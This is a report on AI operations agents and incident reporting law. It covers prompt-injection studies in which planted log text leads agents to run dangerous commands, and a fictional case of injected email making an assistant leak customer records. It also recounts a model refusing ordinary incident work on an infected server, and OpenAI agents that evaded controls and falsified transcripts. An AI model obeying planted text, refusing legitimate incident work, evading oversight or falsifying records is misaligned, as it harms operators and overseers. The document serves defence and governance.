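The newer Claude models did much better than GPT-4o, so the 90% figure from 2025 is probably too high for a good model today. Sonnet 4.6 usually recognised the attack but still ran dangerous commands of its own in about a fifth of its attack trials. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text influenced it even when it didn't obey. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of its trials with harmless logs, slightly more often than under attack, so these commands may have little to do with the attacks.

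Shah worked alone, tested no commercial operations tools, and used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous. The rates could be quite different at a company whose tools accept only a few commands.

### How well agents investigate a break-in

Models have become fairly good at investigating. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them on ten cloud servers that the researchers had set up and broken into. Each model received a read-only copy of the disk, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. It had to reconstruct the intrusion, report the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan. Only 30 to 40% of the attack steps were of a kind that set off alerts, so the model had to search the disk for traces of the rest.

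Security experts broke the task into 280 checkpoints. At each one, a model could earn three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and naming its cause) and two for planning a correct and complete repair. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro marked the reports, and the team averaged their marks. All three models were also being tested, so their marks may be biased towards their own style of report, though averaging should limit this.

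| Model | Detection | Repair planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.7 came first with an average of 72.4% over the two columns, but it refused every time to work on one server, which a malicious software package had infected. Wang and colleagues left that server out of its average. Counting the refusals as zero would lower the average to about 65% and put Opus 4.7 seventh. Operators should probably count them that way, because a model that refuses during an incident is no help, as Hugging Face found in July.

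No model completely solved the task on any of the ten servers. On average, the models scored 75.4% at detecting malicious files, processes and connections, but 58.8% at detecting the hidden mechanisms that let an intruder return after a restart or a cleanup. The security product's own scans scored only 2.1% on those mechanisms. The repair plans usually began well but left out later steps. For example, a plan would include deleting the malicious program but not replacing the stolen passwords, or not checking that the business's own service still worked afterwards. Because the models only wrote plans, the benchmark can't show what would have happened if they had carried them out.

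It also can't show whether a model resists misleading evidence, because resistance to planted instructions isn't among the 52 abilities that Wang and colleagues score. Their simulated intruders hid files and erased traces, which tests whether a model searches thoroughly enough, but not whether it accepts a false diagnosis written by an attacker. A more thorough model could even be at greater risk. In the AIOps experiment, the sample shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders couldn't write to, so the agent was less likely to come across the planted text, but an agent that read every entry would have found it.

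An operator can measure how well an agent resists being misled by giving it the same outage twice, once with a false diagnosis in the logs, and comparing the repairs it chooses.

### One outage, three levels of permission

In a fictional example, an online shop's checkout begins to fail at 3:10 a.m. because a release at 2:55 gave the order service the wrong port number for its database. In a log entry, an outsider blames the payments library and recommends installing an older version. That version has a known flaw that could let an attacker take over the server.

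| What the tool may do | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | It pages the responder and blames the library. She checks the deployment log and rolls back the release | Checkout works at 3:35 |
| Propose repairs | It asks her to approve the older library. She sees that the current one hasn't changed for six weeks, refuses, and approves a rollback instead | Checkout works at 3:25 |
| Act alone | It installs the older library at 3:12 | Checkout is still down, and the server has a serious flaw |

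The good results in the first two rows depend on the responder checking the tool's claim. A tool that can only read can still waste her time or convince her that nothing is wrong. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested a model on logs of simulated attacks. Text planted in the logs spoiled up to 96% of the model's summaries, mostly by making it leave out or play down the attack, and led it to recommend doing nothing in up to 39% of cases. Simple defences reduced the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. The test used only GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that planted text could mislead responders through a model that had no tools to misuse.

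Human approval can fail too. Pasquini and colleagues saw an agent add the exact version of the target's web server to a false diagnosis. The version was correct and the attacker hadn't supplied it, so it could easily convince a tired responder that the diagnosis was sound. The approval screen should therefore show where each piece of evidence came from, whether a visitor could have written it, and any known flaws in the version the tool proposes to install.

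### When a repair may run by itself

Letting the tool act alone makes repairs faster. Suppose the shop has 20 outages a year, automatic repair saves 15 minutes on each, and a minute without a checkout costs £40. The shop then saves £12,000 a year. If a harmful repair lets an attacker into the payments system, the shop loses about £50,000. At the 82% success rate of the hardest pairing in the 2025 experiment, each attack would cost the shop £41,000 on average. One attack every three and a half years would cancel the saving, and an attacker can try every night for almost no money.

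*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on these tools. It finds fairly strong evidence that they help with reading and diagnosis, but much less evidence about letting them change live systems. It recommends stronger checks with each increase in a tool's authority, enforced by software the tool can't bypass. The shop can still automate a few safe repairs. If restarts and rollbacks fix 14 of the 20 outages, the shop keeps £8,400 of the saving.

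An automatic repair has to be reversible. Restarting a service or moving traffic to another server usually qualifies, but installing a package doesn't, as the backdoor in LiteLLM showed. A rollback is borderline because it also installs software, though an older version. The shop should exclude any rollback that would undo a security fix, and allow only one automatic repair per service per hour. Otherwise an outsider could cause errors on purpose to bring back an old flaw.

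The tool's access key should enforce narrow permissions. Shah also told the models to investigate and report without fixing anything. Seven of the eight then ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%. If the key can only restart the order service or restore its previous version, it matters much less whether the model follows its instructions. Shah would let a tool read freely, require approval for changes, and block changes to access rights altogether.

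Before a repair runs, at least one piece of independent evidence from a source that visitors can't write to should support it. In the fictional outage, the deployment log shows a release 15 minutes before the errors began, while only the visitor's text implicates the payments library. Fifty log entries from one visitor count as one source. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking whether a single customer or key accounts for most of the reported failures, and whether the number of events sent matches the number received. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the fields that a cloud provider generates from those its clients supply. Its prototype does this only when linking events, so the full design is untested.

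The tool also has to record its reason before it acts. A useful record lists the alert, the evidence with its trace identifiers, the rule that permits the repair and the exact command. Ordinary software can then reject a repair whose only support is text from a visitor. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that logs its diagnosis in four stages, so engineers can find the stage that went wrong, correct it and rerun the work from there.

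With these rules, the shop's tool could have rolled back the 2:55 release at 3:12 without waking anyone. If the errors hadn't stopped by 3:17, it would have restored the newer release and paged the responder.

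## Incident reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

An operator may have to report an incident to a government office before its engineers have worked out what happened. The deadline depends mostly on whether the company trained the model or only uses it. California, New York and the EU each have rules for developers of the largest models, but these rules don't cover most companies that run an assistant on another company's model. Those companies still have duties under privacy and security law and their contracts.

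### California's short list of incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The company itself must do that much computing, so the online shop wouldn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a rented model on its returns policy.

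A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
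- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, SB 53 applies this shorter deadline only to incidents already on the list. A developer that learned a thief was about to use its stolen model to make a weapon might have no duty under the law to warn anyone until somebody was hurt.

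The report gives the date, a short, plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend it later. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal, which also accepts reports from the public. All frontier developers must report, but the Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation only from those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

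According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's wording supports that conclusion. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of reportable incident is the closest fit, since OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls and falsified parts of some transcripts, but the state would also have had to find a materially higher catastrophic risk.

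A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*). That month he also signed two laws on independent audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The reporting problem was apparently still open in November, when *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

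### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers report to New York's Department of Financial Services. All frontier developers must report, whatever their size, according to another law firm, Davis Polk.

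When Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer could delay that determination by investigating for another week, but a regulator is unlikely to accept this. The department has broad power to write rules under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and may settle such questions. Until it does, it is safer to count from the first reasonable belief that an incident has happened.

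### Two sets of rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for developers of very large models and another for companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses. People easily confuse them because both concern "serious incidents".

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days.

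In the EU, the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets incident reporting deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP. They have ten days to report a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline is longer for a death than for an infrastructure disruption, perhaps because it takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

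After its first report, a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Together, the reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role in the incident, the root cause and the corrective action. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

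Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The supplier must report an incident to the national authority where it happened. The deadline is normally up to 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. An employer that uses the software must promptly tell the supplier about an incident. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on the article, but the accompanying web page gives an outdated start date of August 2026.

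An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include hiring, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cobalt. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The same regulation gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Such a company may therefore deal with the AI Office about both its model and the assistant built on it.

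### An assistant leaks customer records

In a fictional incident, hidden instructions in an email cause the shop's staff assistant to send a file with the names and addresses of 1,200 customers to an outside server on a Monday afternoon. At 9:20 on Tuesday, an analyst reviewing the queue of suspected disclosures finds an odd trace. At 11:00 she confirms from the logs that the file left the company.

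None of the frontier rules apply to the shop, because it rents its model. Article 73 doesn't apply either, because answering staff questions isn't a high-risk use. But the file contains personal data, so the shop must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or Britain's version of it, which has the same deadline. Under Article 33, the shop has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the shop must also tell them without undue delay.

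The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. That suggests the shop became aware at 11:00 on Tuesday, which puts the deadline at 11:00 on Friday. An authority could argue that the trace at 9:20 on Tuesday had already made the shop reasonably certain. The shop should send the notice before 9:20 on Friday to avoid that dispute.

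If a vendor runs the assistant for the shop, the vendor must tell the shop without undue delay. The shop's 72-hour deadline generally starts when the vendor tells it, but the shop's customers are exposed in the meantime, so the contract should give the vendor a fixed limit, such as 12 hours. The shop may also have promised its business customers or insurer faster notice than the law requires.

The model's developer may also want to know about the leak. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, though a leak caused mainly by the shop's own tool may not be attributed to the model. The Code requires signatories to give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents, and the shop could use it to tell the developer.

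These deadlines can change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches. The runbook should therefore state which version of the law it follows and when someone last checked that the version was current.

### Someone steals a model's weights

In the second fictional incident, a Californian developer with annual revenue of $2 billion discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. The developer sells the model in New York and the EU and has signed the Code. At 8:00 on a Monday in February 2027, an alert shows that something read the whole weights file although no engine had started. By 15:00, network records confirm that the copy left the company, but nobody has been hurt.

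| Incident | Deadline | Recipient | Facts still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked customer records | GDPR: 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority | Whether other requests leaked data, and who has the file |
| Stolen weights | EU Code: five days from awareness | AI Office | Who took the weights, how they got in, and whether they have shared them |
| Stolen weights | SB 53: 15 days from discovery, if the theft results in death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | Whether anyone has been harmed |
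| Stolen weights | RAISE Act: 72 hours, if the theft qualifies | New York's Department of Financial Services | Whether New York requires injury too |

The EU deadline is the clearest, because the Code classifies the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer should report the theft to the AI Office by Saturday. It may then have to send updates for a long time, since nobody can take back a copied file and it's unclear when such an incident counts as resolved.

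In California the developer has no duty to report yet, because stolen weights trigger that duty only if the theft causes injury. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also covers thefts causing property damage, but it only helps determine which employees the act protects. New York brought some of its key definitions into line with California's, so it may also require injury. The developer's lawyers should settle that question first, because New York's deadline would be Thursday. The developer could also report voluntarily to both states, which seems wise because the theft cannot be undone.

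### What to add to the runbook

The responder starts by recording when the company became aware of the incident. The laws use different words for this moment, so she records when the first signal arrived, when somebody first thought an incident likely, and when the evidence confirmed it. She gives all the times in one time zone and names the people who knew. The names could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where one team had seen warning signs that the responders in July didn't know about. A regulator might well decide that the company knew as soon as the first team did.

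She then pages the legal owner, a named lawyer with a deputy, who decides which rules apply and keeps track of the deadlines. For a company like the shop, the lawyer can mostly work out in advance which rules apply, since it won't suddenly become a frontier developer.

The legal owner sends the first notice on time even if it is incomplete. The GDPR allows a company to supply information in stages. For the leaked file, a good first notice would state that the team has confirmed from the logs that 1,200 names and addresses were disclosed, that it suspects an email caused the disclosure, that the search for other affected requests is unfinished, and that the shop will send an update by Monday. It shouldn't say that "only" 1,200 customers are affected, because the search could find more. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for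 reasonable statements made in good faith. Recording what is uncertain makes it easier to show that a mistake was honest.

The team also has to keep evidence for later updates. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered across systems and easily overwritten before the provider becomes aware of it. If the developer kept full prompts for 30 days, as the shop does, the text from the day of the theft would disappear at about the time of its first four-week update. The runbook should therefore have the responder suspend deletion when she records the time of awareness. For high-risk systems, Article 73 will also require the supplier to tell the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The supplier should copy the system first and experiment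 on the copy.

### Should companies report before they know the facts?

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that timely reports let public authorities respond to emerging risks. An office that receives reports from several developers could also notice that the same intruder has attacked them all, which no developer could see alone. A short deadline gives a company less time to find reasons not to report.

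The main objection to short deadlines is that early reports are often wrong. If a 72-hour clock had started on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 23 July. OpenAI would probably have reported that it had shut down every job using the models behind the attack, but it had missed one version, which it didn't find until 29 July. A report sent within the Code's five-day limit would have contained the same mistake, but one sent after 15 days would not.

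A mistake in an early incident report does little harm if the regulator expects corrections. It is more serious if officials publish the first version or punish companies for revising it, because lawyers will then advise their clients to write as little as possible. California has exempted incident reports from its public records law, partly because publicity could compromise the response, and this should make developers more willing to send an incomplete report.

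Reporting also takes responders' time, although nobody seems to have published figures on how much. An analyst should need perhaps half an hour to write one short summary that the legal owner can adapt for each office, whereas answering separate questions from three regulators could take her away from the investigation for a day. California and New York can both accept a suitable federal reporting rule in place of their own, so a rule from Congress or a federal agency would reduce the duplication.

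Early reporting is probably worth these drawbacks, but even a 72-hour deadline is too slow to protect other victims, because attackers may try stolen credentials within hours, as they did after LiteLLM's October compromise. A company should phone anyone whose keys or data are at risk as soon as it learns of the risk, whatever the legal deadline. For California, shortening the deadline matters less than expanding the list of incidents that companies must report. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face attack, because the state decided that the attack didn't qualify.
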